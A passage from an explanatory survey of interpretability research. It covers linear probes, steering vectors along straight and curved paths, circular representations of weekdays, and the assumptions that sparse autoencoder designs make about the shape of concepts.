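A short calculation explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when m·p = 1, which happens at (m, p) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). It is white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose that the activations contain both m and p as straight directions, and that a linear probe computes w₁m + w₂p + b. To be positive for both black cases, it needs

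w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0,

and adding these gives b > 0. To be negative for both white cases, it needs w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which give b < 0. No linear probe can do both, even though everything it needs is there in linear form. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by p, which is why it succeeded.

So the analysts had used the wrong coordinates. If we swap the colours of all the discs and also swap whose turn it is, the same moves are legal. This swap changes which discs are "black" and "white" but not which are "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and they note that in hindsight the model's labels suit the symmetry of the game. Some of the model's attention heads also attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's.

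The researchers then tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they flipped a disc by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.72 without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activations over several steps using the gradients of a nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12. When the researchers erased a disc by adding the direction for "empty", the average was 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for Li and colleagues' method.

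Good probe accuracy alone would not have been enough to conclude this. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can also read the board from a one-layer version of OthelloGPT, but interventions indicate that this model doesn't use that board to choose its moves. Even the full model sometimes works without the complete board, since from about the middle of a game onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

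Their paper also gives an example that suggests whether a representation is "linear" can depend on how we describe what it represents. The force of gravity depends on the square of a distance. If a network that computes this force has a neuron equal to the squared distance, that neuron represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly. Whether a probe finds a straight direction depends on which of the two the researcher uses as the label.

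### A probe that succeeds too easily

An accurate linear probe can also mislead, because a probe can be accurate even on a network that has learned nothing. Each unit in an untrained network computes some random function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough random functions can approximate almost any smooth function. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, so it will succeed on any untrained network that is wide enough. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) conclude that high accuracy may come from the network's width and not from anything it has learned.

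They propose also running the prediction backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the concepts from the activations, and its R² is the share of the concepts' variance that it explains. Reverse predictivity is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the concepts explains. Suppose an activation is (z, 10u), where z is the concept and u is an unrelated variable, each with variance 1. A probe recovers z perfectly, so the forward R² is 1. But z accounts for only 1 of the 101 units of variance in the activation, so the reverse R² is about 0.01.

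Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They drew two numbers at random, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small ReLU network. In an untrained network, the forward R² was close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide, while the reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. They also trained networks to recover the two numbers through a linear readout, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). At a width of 1,024, the forward R² was 1.000 in both cases, but the reverse R² was 0.9935 with weight decay and 0.7841 without it. The two numbers can therefore account for very different shares of the activations in networks whose probes are equally accurate.

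A readout needs large weights to recover a number from a direction with little variance. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it pushes the network to use more of its variance to represent the numbers.

Real image models fall in between. The researchers drew scenes with people and animals at known positions and gave them to DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. Linear probes recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88, but the reverse R² was only 0.18. An untrained copy had a reverse R² of 0.02, although a well-tuned probe reached a forward R² of 0.66 on it. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had the best forward R² and a lower reverse R² than the smallest. Training a probe on one drawing style and testing it on another lowered the correlation between predicted and true positions from 0.91 to 0.65.

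A low reverse R² rules out the claim that the probed concept is one of the main axes along which the model organises its inputs, but not the weaker claim that the concept is stored as a straight direction. In the example of (z, 10u), z lies along a straight direction that the next layer could easily read. A model that has to represent thousands of things can't give each of them most of its variance, and Kutluozen and colleagues agree that nobody should expect it to.

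The reverse test is also linear, so it can fail the same way a probe does. Suppose a network represents an angle θ, spread evenly between −π and π, as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. The angle completely determines the activation, yet a linear function of θ explains only 30% of the activation's variance. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that their tests give a low score to anything a network represents faithfully along a curve.

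### Do right angles between concepts mean anything?

If concepts are directions, the angles between them might also carry information. For example, two concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, might lie at right angles. But angles depend on the choice of coordinates. If the output vectors change to match, any invertible change of coordinates in the last layer leaves every token's score the same, but it can greatly change the angles between those vectors.

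Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed the causal inner product to settle how to measure angles between concepts. They defined concepts by pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", and looked for an inner product that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. They proved that under this product, the direction that separates the word pairs, the direction a probe reads and the direction that steers the model are the same. In the language model Llama 2, they found that concepts such as gender and translation from English to French came out nearly at right angles.

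In practice, their inner product amounts to whitening the output vectors, or rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Lee and colleagues describe later work showing that whitening can make even random vectors look nearly orthogonal. For example, suppose vectors have 1,001 coordinates, with the first typically about 100 in size and the others about 1. Two random vectors whose first coordinate is 100 have a cosine similarity of about 10,000/11,000, or 0.91, because the first coordinate dominates. Whitening divides that coordinate by 100, and the cosine is then typically no more than a few hundredths, as it is for most random pairs in a space this large.

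So right angles after whitening are weak evidence that two concepts are independent, unless random vectors treated the same way form other angles. This criticism doesn't affect the theorem about the three directions, but that theorem covers only the last layer and concepts that come in pairs.

### Circles and onions

The best-known counterexample to the strong form is how language models represent days of the week and months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave models 49 questions about days, such as which day is two days from Monday, and 144 about months. They plotted the activations for the starting day or month along their two main directions of variation. At many layers, the days lay in order around a circle, and so did the months. Karkada and colleagues' account of word statistics predicts this shape.

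Suppose that the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). A probe that reads the first coordinate outputs the cosine of each day's angle:

- Monday: 1
- Tuesday and Sunday: 0.62
- Wednesday and Saturday: −0.22
- Thursday and Friday: −0.90

With a threshold of 0.8, the probe can pick out Monday perfectly, and six similar probes can do the same for the other days. But their accuracy doesn't show that the days are in order, or that Sunday is next to Monday. The Monday probe gives Tuesday and Sunday the same output, because they differ only at right angles to its weights. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could easily conclude that the model stores seven separate directions. A sparse autoencoder, which also builds activations out of straight directions, can break up a circle in a similar way.

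A model can have a circle in its activations without using it to compute. Engels and colleagues found one in GPT-2, which couldn't do the calendar questions at all. They argue that larger models do use their circles. But a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues found that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition, so even a model that can answer such questions may not use its circle to do so.

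Recurrent networks provide another counterexample. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) processes a text one token at a time and stores its memory of the text in a single vector. Csordás and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that GRUs can encode a token's position in the size of its contribution to this vector, so that the positions form layers like those of an onion.

A simplified version in one dimension has two tokens, s₁ and s₂, each either 1 or −1. The network stores both along the same direction, as s₁ + 0.1·s₂. The possible values, from smallest to largest, are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, for which s₂ is −1, 1, −1 and 1. No single threshold separates the two values of s₂, so a linear probe for s₂ fails. But we can find s₁ from the sign, subtract it, and read s₂ from what remains.

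### Does adding vectors make a transformer linear?

In the residual stream, the activation at a late layer is the sum of everything that earlier blocks wrote. People often cite this additive structure as a reason why steering vectors should work, but John Hewitt disputes the argument in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. If a researcher adds v at layer 10, the later blocks read the changed stream and their outputs change nonlinearly, so the activation at layer 20 is not simply the old one plus v.

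For example, suppose a block takes a number x and returns x + ReLU(x − 1). Adding 1 to x = 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, but adding 1 to x = 1 raises it from 1 to 3. The same steering vector has twice the effect from the second starting point, even though the block adds its result to the stream exactly as a transformer block does.

Hewitt also points out that a network with no residual stream fits the same description, because its latest activation can be written as a sum over all its layers in which the last layer has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. Being a weighted sum therefore doesn't make a network linear, since any network can be written that way.

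Hewitt grants that steering a model by adding vectors often changes its behaviour in useful ways, and suggests that residual connections may make it easy for training to find functions that respond well to additions. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that steering will work, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

### The straight path between two days

On the circle of seven days, neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. Monday and Thursday are three steps, or about 154.3 degrees, apart. Steering from Monday to Thursday along a straight line moves the activation through the inside of the circle. The midpoint of that line is in the direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is only cos(77.1°) ≈ 0.22 radii from the centre and at least 0.8 radii from every day.

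Reusing the vector causes a bigger problem. The vector from Monday to Thursday means "three days later" when it starts at Monday. Adding it to Thursday should give Sunday, but the result is 2.9 from the centre, far outside the circle. Moving every day forward by three is a rotation, and adding a single vector can't reproduce it.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether real models respond better to steering along the curve. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages in their known order. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along this curve or in a straight line.

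To judge the results, they drew a second curve through the model's ordinary outputs, each treated as a set of probabilities over the possible answers. They measured the distance between two such sets, p and q, as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when p and q are identical. The table gives the distance from the steered outputs to the nearest point on that curve, added up along the path.

| Task | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
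|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve, but jumped between answers that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues call this jumping teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words became more likely than any of the answers close to the path.

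The comparison somewhat favours the curve. Both methods start and end at the same two activations and differ only in the path between them. The curve is built to pass through the averages for the days in between, so it isn't surprising that the model names those days along the way. Someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday doesn't need the intermediate days.

A test in the opposite direction avoids some of this problem. The researchers chose a path along the curve of ordinary outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, while a straight line matched it with 0.42. The match was much weaker for ages, where the figures were 0.47 and 0.24.

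Steering to an intermediate value is a harder test of straight lines, because the activations must stop partway along the line. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve. The researchers steered activations for a mean of 300 towards a mean of 500, along the straight line to the average activation for 700. The predicted mean moved to 500, but the predictions became far more spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100.

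They also found that probes could tell different means apart with an accuracy of 0.87 to 0.99, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked only on nearby means, and its accuracy fell with distance from that range. Each short stretch of the curve had its own direction that separated the means well, so an accurate probe on one stretch was not evidence that a single direction represents the mean across the whole curve.

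### Is a smooth curve a better assumption?

A researcher who draws a curve through seven points also assumes that the places between the points mean something. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on the circle of weekdays in the same Llama model. When they moved the activation along the circle at layer 2, the response in later layers hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Steering at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, gave a smooth response, probably because little computation remains between that layer and the output.

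The gaps between days might still represent something, such as the time of day. Engels and colleagues noticed that phrases like "early morning" shift a day's representation towards the previous day's. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, they found that moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours.

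Sentences that were uncertain between two days didn't produce activations in the gap between those days either. As the sentences became less definite about the day, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one day or the other. In one set of sentences about days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the radius. The activations for these sentences therefore occupy part of the inside of the circle, but they miss most of the straight path between two days.

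Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. The evidence is strong for weekdays but weaker for curves in general, because there are only seven days to represent, whereas a mean between 300 and 700 can take any value in that range. Their steering result also relies partly on the idea that natural activations lie where the model is insensitive to small changes, and they note that researchers don't yet fully understand why such regions exist.

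### Why straight lines often work anyway

A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance. On the circle of seven days, the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 of the radius from the centre, so a straight path between neighbouring days stays close to the circle. In OthelloGPT, adding one vector per change worked at least as well as the more complicated nonlinear edits.

The weekday experiments also contain evidence for straight directions. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, and replaced that name with each of the other six. Changing the excerpt moved the activations a long way, but it mostly shifted all seven days together and kept the circle's orientation. Activations for the same day typically scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, which fell to 0.23 after the researchers subtracted each excerpt's average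 over the seven days. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is therefore much the same in different texts, as steering requires. It differs from the vector from Thursday to Friday, so a single vector for "the next day" would still fail.

Time of day also had a useful straight direction, at right angles to the circle. Adding a vector along it moved the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, even though the added vectors were no larger than those that had no effect along the circle.

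For broader traits, curved steering has a mixed record. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that bends the steering path to follow the training activations. It compared how far this method and ordinary linear steering could shift the behaviour of two small models on eight traits. Curved steering was ahead in 10 of the 16 comparisons, linear steering was ahead in five, and they tied in one. Each method was sometimes far ahead. On Phi-3.5-mini, curved steering raised the probability of choosing answers that accept human correction by 93.4 percentage points, against 2.1 for linear steering. On Llama 3.2 1B, linear steering raised a score for rudeness by 85.7 points out of 100, against 26.1 for curved steering.

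Raval and colleagues suggest that the traits differ in how curved their activations are. Methods that account for curvature take longer to run than linear ones and need thousands of examples. Wurgaft and colleagues' version also requires the order of the answers in advance, which is obvious for weekdays but unclear for something like flattery. A nonlinear map with enough freedom can also find structure that the model doesn't use.

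In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for ways to predict whether a single vector would be enough to steer a behaviour, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Earlier work on the same sets had found that steering worked well for some behaviours and badly for others, and that even a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on particular prompts. Each training example gives a difference between an activation with the behaviour and one without it, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions, and when the steering direction separated the two groups of activations well. Researchers can check both before steering, because the checks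 use only the training activations.

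## What does a sparse autoencoder assume about the shape of concepts?

Linear probes and steering vectors start from a concept that a researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own directions, often tens of thousands of them, and researchers name each one afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it. The resulting list may not be an inventory of the model's concepts, because it also depends on the SAE's assumptions. Every SAE builds activations out of straight directions, and the rule that decides when a latent switches on adds further assumptions, which differ between designs.

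### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an activation x into a vector z with one number per latent, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = g(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each row of W is the direction that one latent reads, and each column of D is the direction that the same latent writes. The biases b and c are constant vectors. The function g sets most of the scores in Wx + b to zero and leaves no negative numbers. Training looks for the values of W, D, b and c that minimise

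‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

on average over many activations. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, R(z) is a penalty for using many latents, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The common designs differ mainly in g:

- ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and R(z) is the sum of the latents' outputs.
- JumpReLU keeps a score unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. R(z) is the number of active latents.
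- TopK keeps the k largest positive scores. It needs no penalty, because k already limits how many latents are active.

For scores of 3, 1, 0.5 and −2, ReLU gives (3, 1, 0.5, 0), JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.8 gives (3, 1, 0, 0), and TopK with k = 1 gives (3, 0, 0, 0).

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU as projections, which replace the encoder's scores with the nearest point in some allowed set. For ReLU, the set contains every vector with no negative entries. For TopK, the vectors must also have at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines a shifted ReLU with a step function, which projects onto the corners of a cube. A single projection may not reach the best sparse description of an activation, so training finds a dictionary that suits the encoder, which may not be the best dictionary for the data.

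### Where a latent fires

The receptive field of a latent is the set of activations for which its output is positive. Someone who labels a latent "Monday" assumes that its receptive field contains the activations about Monday and little else. An SAE can therefore give a concept its own latent only if the SAE's design allows a receptive field of the right shape.

A ReLU latent fires when w·x + b > 0, where w is the direction it reads and b is its bias. The inputs that make it fire form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU only moves the boundary. Both designs therefore assume that concepts are linearly separable, meaning a flat boundary can divide each concept from all the others.

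Suppose that activations for one concept lie on a ring of radius 1 and activations for another lie on a ring of radius 3 in the same plane, both centred at the origin. Take a latent whose w has length 1 and lies in that plane. If it fires anywhere on the inner ring, then 1 + b > 0, because w·x is at most 1 there. Its score at the outer point 3w is 3 + b, which is also positive, so the latent must fire on part of the outer ring too.

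Several latents together can isolate some concepts that a single latent can't. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions in terms of a concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it. A single ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if the concept's hull doesn't touch the hull of everything else. A group of latents, all of which must fire, can isolate it only if no other points lie inside its hull.

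Three latents can isolate the inner ring if their boundaries are 1.2 from the centre and face in directions 120 degrees apart. All three fire together only inside a triangle with corners 2.4 from the centre, and this triangle contains the whole inner ring and none of the outer one. But each latent also fires on nearly two-thirds of the outer ring, so nobody who looked at them one at a time would connect them with the inner ring. No group of ReLU latents that must all fire can isolate the outer ring, because its convex hull contains the inner ring.

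TopK works differently, because whether a latent fires also depends on the scores of the other latents. Without a bias, the score of latent i is wᵢ·x. Multiplying x by any positive factor multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking and the signs stay the same and TopK selects the same k latents. The selection therefore depends only on the direction of x. Each receptive field is made of cones with their tips at the origin, and TopK can only isolate concepts that differ in angle.

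Two points in the same direction, one on the inner ring and one on the outer, therefore activate the same latents, but the outer point activates them three times as strongly. The decoder can use that difference in strength, but a list of active latents leaves it out. Most implementations subtract a learned vector from x before encoding, which moves the tips of the cones from the origin to that vector.

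TopK also uses the same number of latents for every activation. This amounts to assuming that all concepts have the same dimensionality, although one may vary along a single line and another in 30 independent directions.

### Testing the mismatch

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on data with known concepts. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of its activations that fall on the concept with the share of the concept's examples that activate it. A perfect latent scores 1.

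The first experiment used six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart at alternating distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. The three outer clusters form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 from the origin, so the inner clusters lie inside it and no half-space can isolate any one of them. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one. The autoencoder designs had similar reconstruction errors, so this usual measure of quality did little to reveal the problem.

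TopK was mediocre on both clusters and did no better on the outer one than on the inner one, even though the clusters differ in angle. A sparse autoencoder may therefore fail to learn to isolate a concept even when its design allows it.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on a cluster surrounded by others, reporting the best of ten training runs. With a ReLU SAE, a single latent had an F1 of 0.405, and requiring seven latents to fire together raised it to 0.887. With a TopK SAE, F1 rose from 0.441 for one latent to 0.958 for three. Combining latents helped less consistently in real image and text data. The best ReLU result came from several latents for 13 of 15 concepts, but the best result overall came from a single TopK latent for 12 of the 15. Competition between latents can give one TopK latent a receptive field that would take several ReLU latents to produce.

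To test the effect of dimensionality, Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The 6-dimensional cluster needed k = 8. The other designs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and explained at least 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

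The researchers then trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech. TopK needed a different k to reconstruct each part of speech well, and the ReLU and JumpReLU latents isolated some parts of speech better than others. They saw similar differences when they tried to isolate ten classes of image in DINOv2, a vision model.

### An autoencoder based on distance

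Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE without these two assumptions, called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder). Each latent has a prototype, a point pᵢ in activation space, and its score falls with the squared distance from that point:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − pᵢ‖²)

Here λ controls how quickly the score falls. The sparsemax function projects the scores onto the set of non-negative vectors that sum to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 4, the outputs are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so the most distant prototype is inactive. The number of active latents can vary from one activation to the next.

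A SpaDE latent fires only near its prototype, so it can isolate a cluster that others surround. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 score of 1 on both the inner and outer clusters, on parts of speech, and on some of the image classes, including French horns and gas pumps. But SpaDE itself assumes that distance separates concepts. Its inventors say so and don't present SpaDE as the best SAE for every purpose. They tested it only on mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb.

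Text usually involves many concepts at once, and SpaDE did much worse on a real language model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained SAEs on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while every ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAE explained at least 84%. Two of SpaDE's four inventors worked on this study.

Bhalla and colleagues also explain why point-based designs have trouble with combinations. If a model represents "a cold Monday" by adding a vector for cold to a vector for Monday, the resulting activation is close to neither vector, so the combination needs its own prototype. Covering every combination of seven days and five kinds of weather takes 35 prototypes, whereas an SAE that adds directions needs only 12 directions.

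### Seven days, seven latents

An SAE that adds directions together has a different problem with the circle on which some language models place the days of the week. Suppose the circle has radius 1, and a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.7 has one latent for each day, which reads and writes that day's direction. For Monday, the Monday latent scores 1, and the Tuesday and Sunday latents come next at 0.62, which is below the threshold. Exactly one latent therefore fires for each day, and the reconstruction is perfect.

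No two of these latents ever fire together, so their activity alone makes the days look like seven unrelated concepts, as seven separate probes would. But the decoder preserves the order of the days, since neighbouring days have the most similar directions.

Two latents could represent the whole circle. With a decoder bias of −1 along both axes, they could output 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, where θ is the angle of the day. Both outputs are positive for all seven days. But this solution has two active latents per day, with outputs that add up to 2 on average, while the seven-latent solution has one active latent per day, with an output of 1. The seven-latent solution therefore has a lower sparsity penalty, whether R(z) counts active latents or adds up their outputs.

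The same arithmetic can explain feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, even when the larger SAE has not found finer concepts. Suppose that a variable can take any value around a circle, such as the orientation of a curve in an image, and that only the nearest latent fires. With m evenly spaced latents, the largest squared error is sin²(180°/m), which is 0.5 for four latents, 0.15 for eight and 0.02 for 24. Adding latents therefore improves the reconstruction without increasing the number that fire, although the model still has just one variable.

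In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found this tiling when they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until the circle had dozens of them. They worry that SAEs may use so many latents on common shapes like this that they leave too few for rarer concepts. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

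However, Michaud and colleagues also found that SAEs did not tile the shape when its points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. In that case, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss. The researchers don't know which case is closer to real activations, or whether real SAEs waste latents by tiling.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues treat an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, such as a point on the circle of days plus a point on a curve of temperatures. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one of these manifolds:

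- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, as with the two latents for the circle of days.
- In shattering, each latent fires on its own patch of the manifold and rarely alongside the others, as with the seven latents for the seven days.
- In dilution, several latents fire at every point and the set changes gradually along the manifold, so that many partly redundant latents share the work.

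To see when each one occurs, they built a benchmark with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four of these manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of k from 3 to 25, then measured how well a few latents could reconstruct each manifold. They allowed about as many latents as the manifold needs dimensions, which is two for a circle and three for a sphere.

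Capture was best at about k = 4. Below that, the SAE used the same latents for unrelated manifolds. At high k, many redundant latents fired at each point, and individual latents became less specific. Capture therefore depends on k even with ideal data, and in a real model researchers have to choose k without knowing how many manifolds are active.

Bhalla and colleagues trained ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, along with two variants of TopK, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents each. They chose concepts with a natural order or shape, such as days, years, ages, colours and temperatures. For each concept, they added latents one by one in order of how much they helped to reconstruct it. The reconstruction kept improving even when there were many more latents than dimensions in the concept's manifold, which is a sign of dilution.

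Some latents for years responded to the last digit, firing once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Someone who examined only one last-digit latent could easily miss that it helps represent a position in time. For the days of the week, the receptive fields also depended on the design of the SAE, with divisions by angle for TopK and flat boundaries for ReLU.

### Finding the latents that belong together

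If one concept is spread over many latents, a researcher has to find the group before interpreting it. Comparing decoder directions can miss members of the same group. In the example of the seven days, Monday and Wednesday have a cosine similarity of −0.22, which is not far from the near-zero similarity that two unrelated latents might easily have.

Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which latents fire together. They set sᵢ to 1 when latent i fires and to −1 when it doesn't, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

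p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall, so that a latent that fires on almost everything doesn't appear linked to every other latent. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after accounting for all the others. It is mostly positive within a captured manifold, where latents fire together, and mostly negative within a shattered one, where they exclude each other. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative links. The grouping method uses the strength of the links and ignores their sign, so that latents for different days can end up in the same group.

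They compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together separated the three concepts most clearly, while decoder similarity didn't separate them. When they applied the Ising method to a whole SAE without labels, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group they hadn't looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific text.

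Bhalla and colleagues call this a workaround. Many latents respond to more than one concept, which makes the groups less distinct. Nobody has a list of a real model's manifolds, so researchers can't check how many the method missed.

### Is the fault in the autoencoder or in how people read it?

SAEs can preserve curved concepts, even when they split them across many latents. Bhalla and colleagues argue that if the activations for the days of the week lie near a circle, and an SAE reconstructs each one closely, the seven reconstructions must also lie near a circle, no matter how many latents produced them. They attribute many negative findings about SAEs to interpreting latents one at a time. When they compared SAEs of different designs, individual latents matched poorly, but the SAEs' overall outputs on activations from a particular manifold matched well.

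The defence is correct but limited. The original activations preserve the geometry too, and people train SAEs because they can't read those activations directly. Good reconstruction on average also doesn't guarantee good reconstruction of every concept, because an SAE that explains 85% of the variance could lose most of a concept that accounts for very little of it.

It is also unclear how much the defence explains about unstable dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Bhalla and colleagues reply that many tilings can represent the same manifold equally well, so different lists of latents may be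 equally valid.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, and most latents reappeared in either nearly all or almost none. The unstable latents came from much the same subspace each time, which partly supports the geometric explanation.

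But that subspace effectively spanned about 60% of the activation space's dimensions, while a circle of days needs only two. A circle tiled by four or more evenly spaced latents also couldn't produce instability by this measure, because every latent would be within 45 degrees of one in any other such tiling, giving a cosine similarity above 0.7. Higher-dimensional shapes leave more room for different tilings.

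The unstable latents also mattered less to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how rarely they fire, and still found a much smaller effect. Automatically written descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones. Many unstable latents seem to detect fragments of spelling, which have no obvious place on a smooth curve.

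Some of the instability may come from training. *Aligned Training* (2026) points out that the encoder and decoder learn separately, and that doubling a ReLU latent's activation and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Its training method addresses both sources of freedom, and it made ReLU and TopK dictionaries considerably more stable. If the instability were purely geometric, we would not expect this improvement.

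Geometry explains more clearly why steering with a single latent can fail. Adding the Thursday latent's direction, (−0.90, 0.43), to the activation for Monday, (1, 0), gives (0.10, 0.43). This point is only 0.45 from the centre, and none of the seven day latents reaches its threshold of 0.7 there. Also subtracting the Monday direction gives Thursday exactly. Bhalla and colleagues offer a similar explanation for brittle steering in real models, but they cite earlier work as evidence of the brittleness and didn't test whether steering with a group of latents fixes it.

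### Replacing directions with blocks

Another response is to have the autoencoder learn blocks of directions instead of single directions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) typically use blocks of two to four. In two of their three designs, the encoder keeps the k blocks with the longest output vectors, and the numbers inside an active block can be positive or negative, so one block can represent a whole circle. Rotating a block's coordinates, and its decoder directions to match, changes neither the length of its output nor the reconstruction, so the individual directions in a block have no meaning of their own. The researchers interpret a block by plotting its outputs along the directions in which they vary most.

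On synthetic sums of known manifolds, the best-matching blocks recovered each manifold with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE's latents. A large advantage is unsurprising here because the data exactly followed the assumption behind the blocks.

In InceptionV1, an older image model, earlier researchers had found separate neurons, and later separate SAE latents, that each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found a single block that was active for every orientation. As they rotated a curve through 360 degrees, the block's output traced a closed loop. Most of the variation in the output came from three components, which repeat once, twice and three times per turn. The component that repeats twice could explain why some of the neurons respond the same way when a curve is turned by 180 degrees, a pattern that is hard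 to see from a list of separate orientation detectors.

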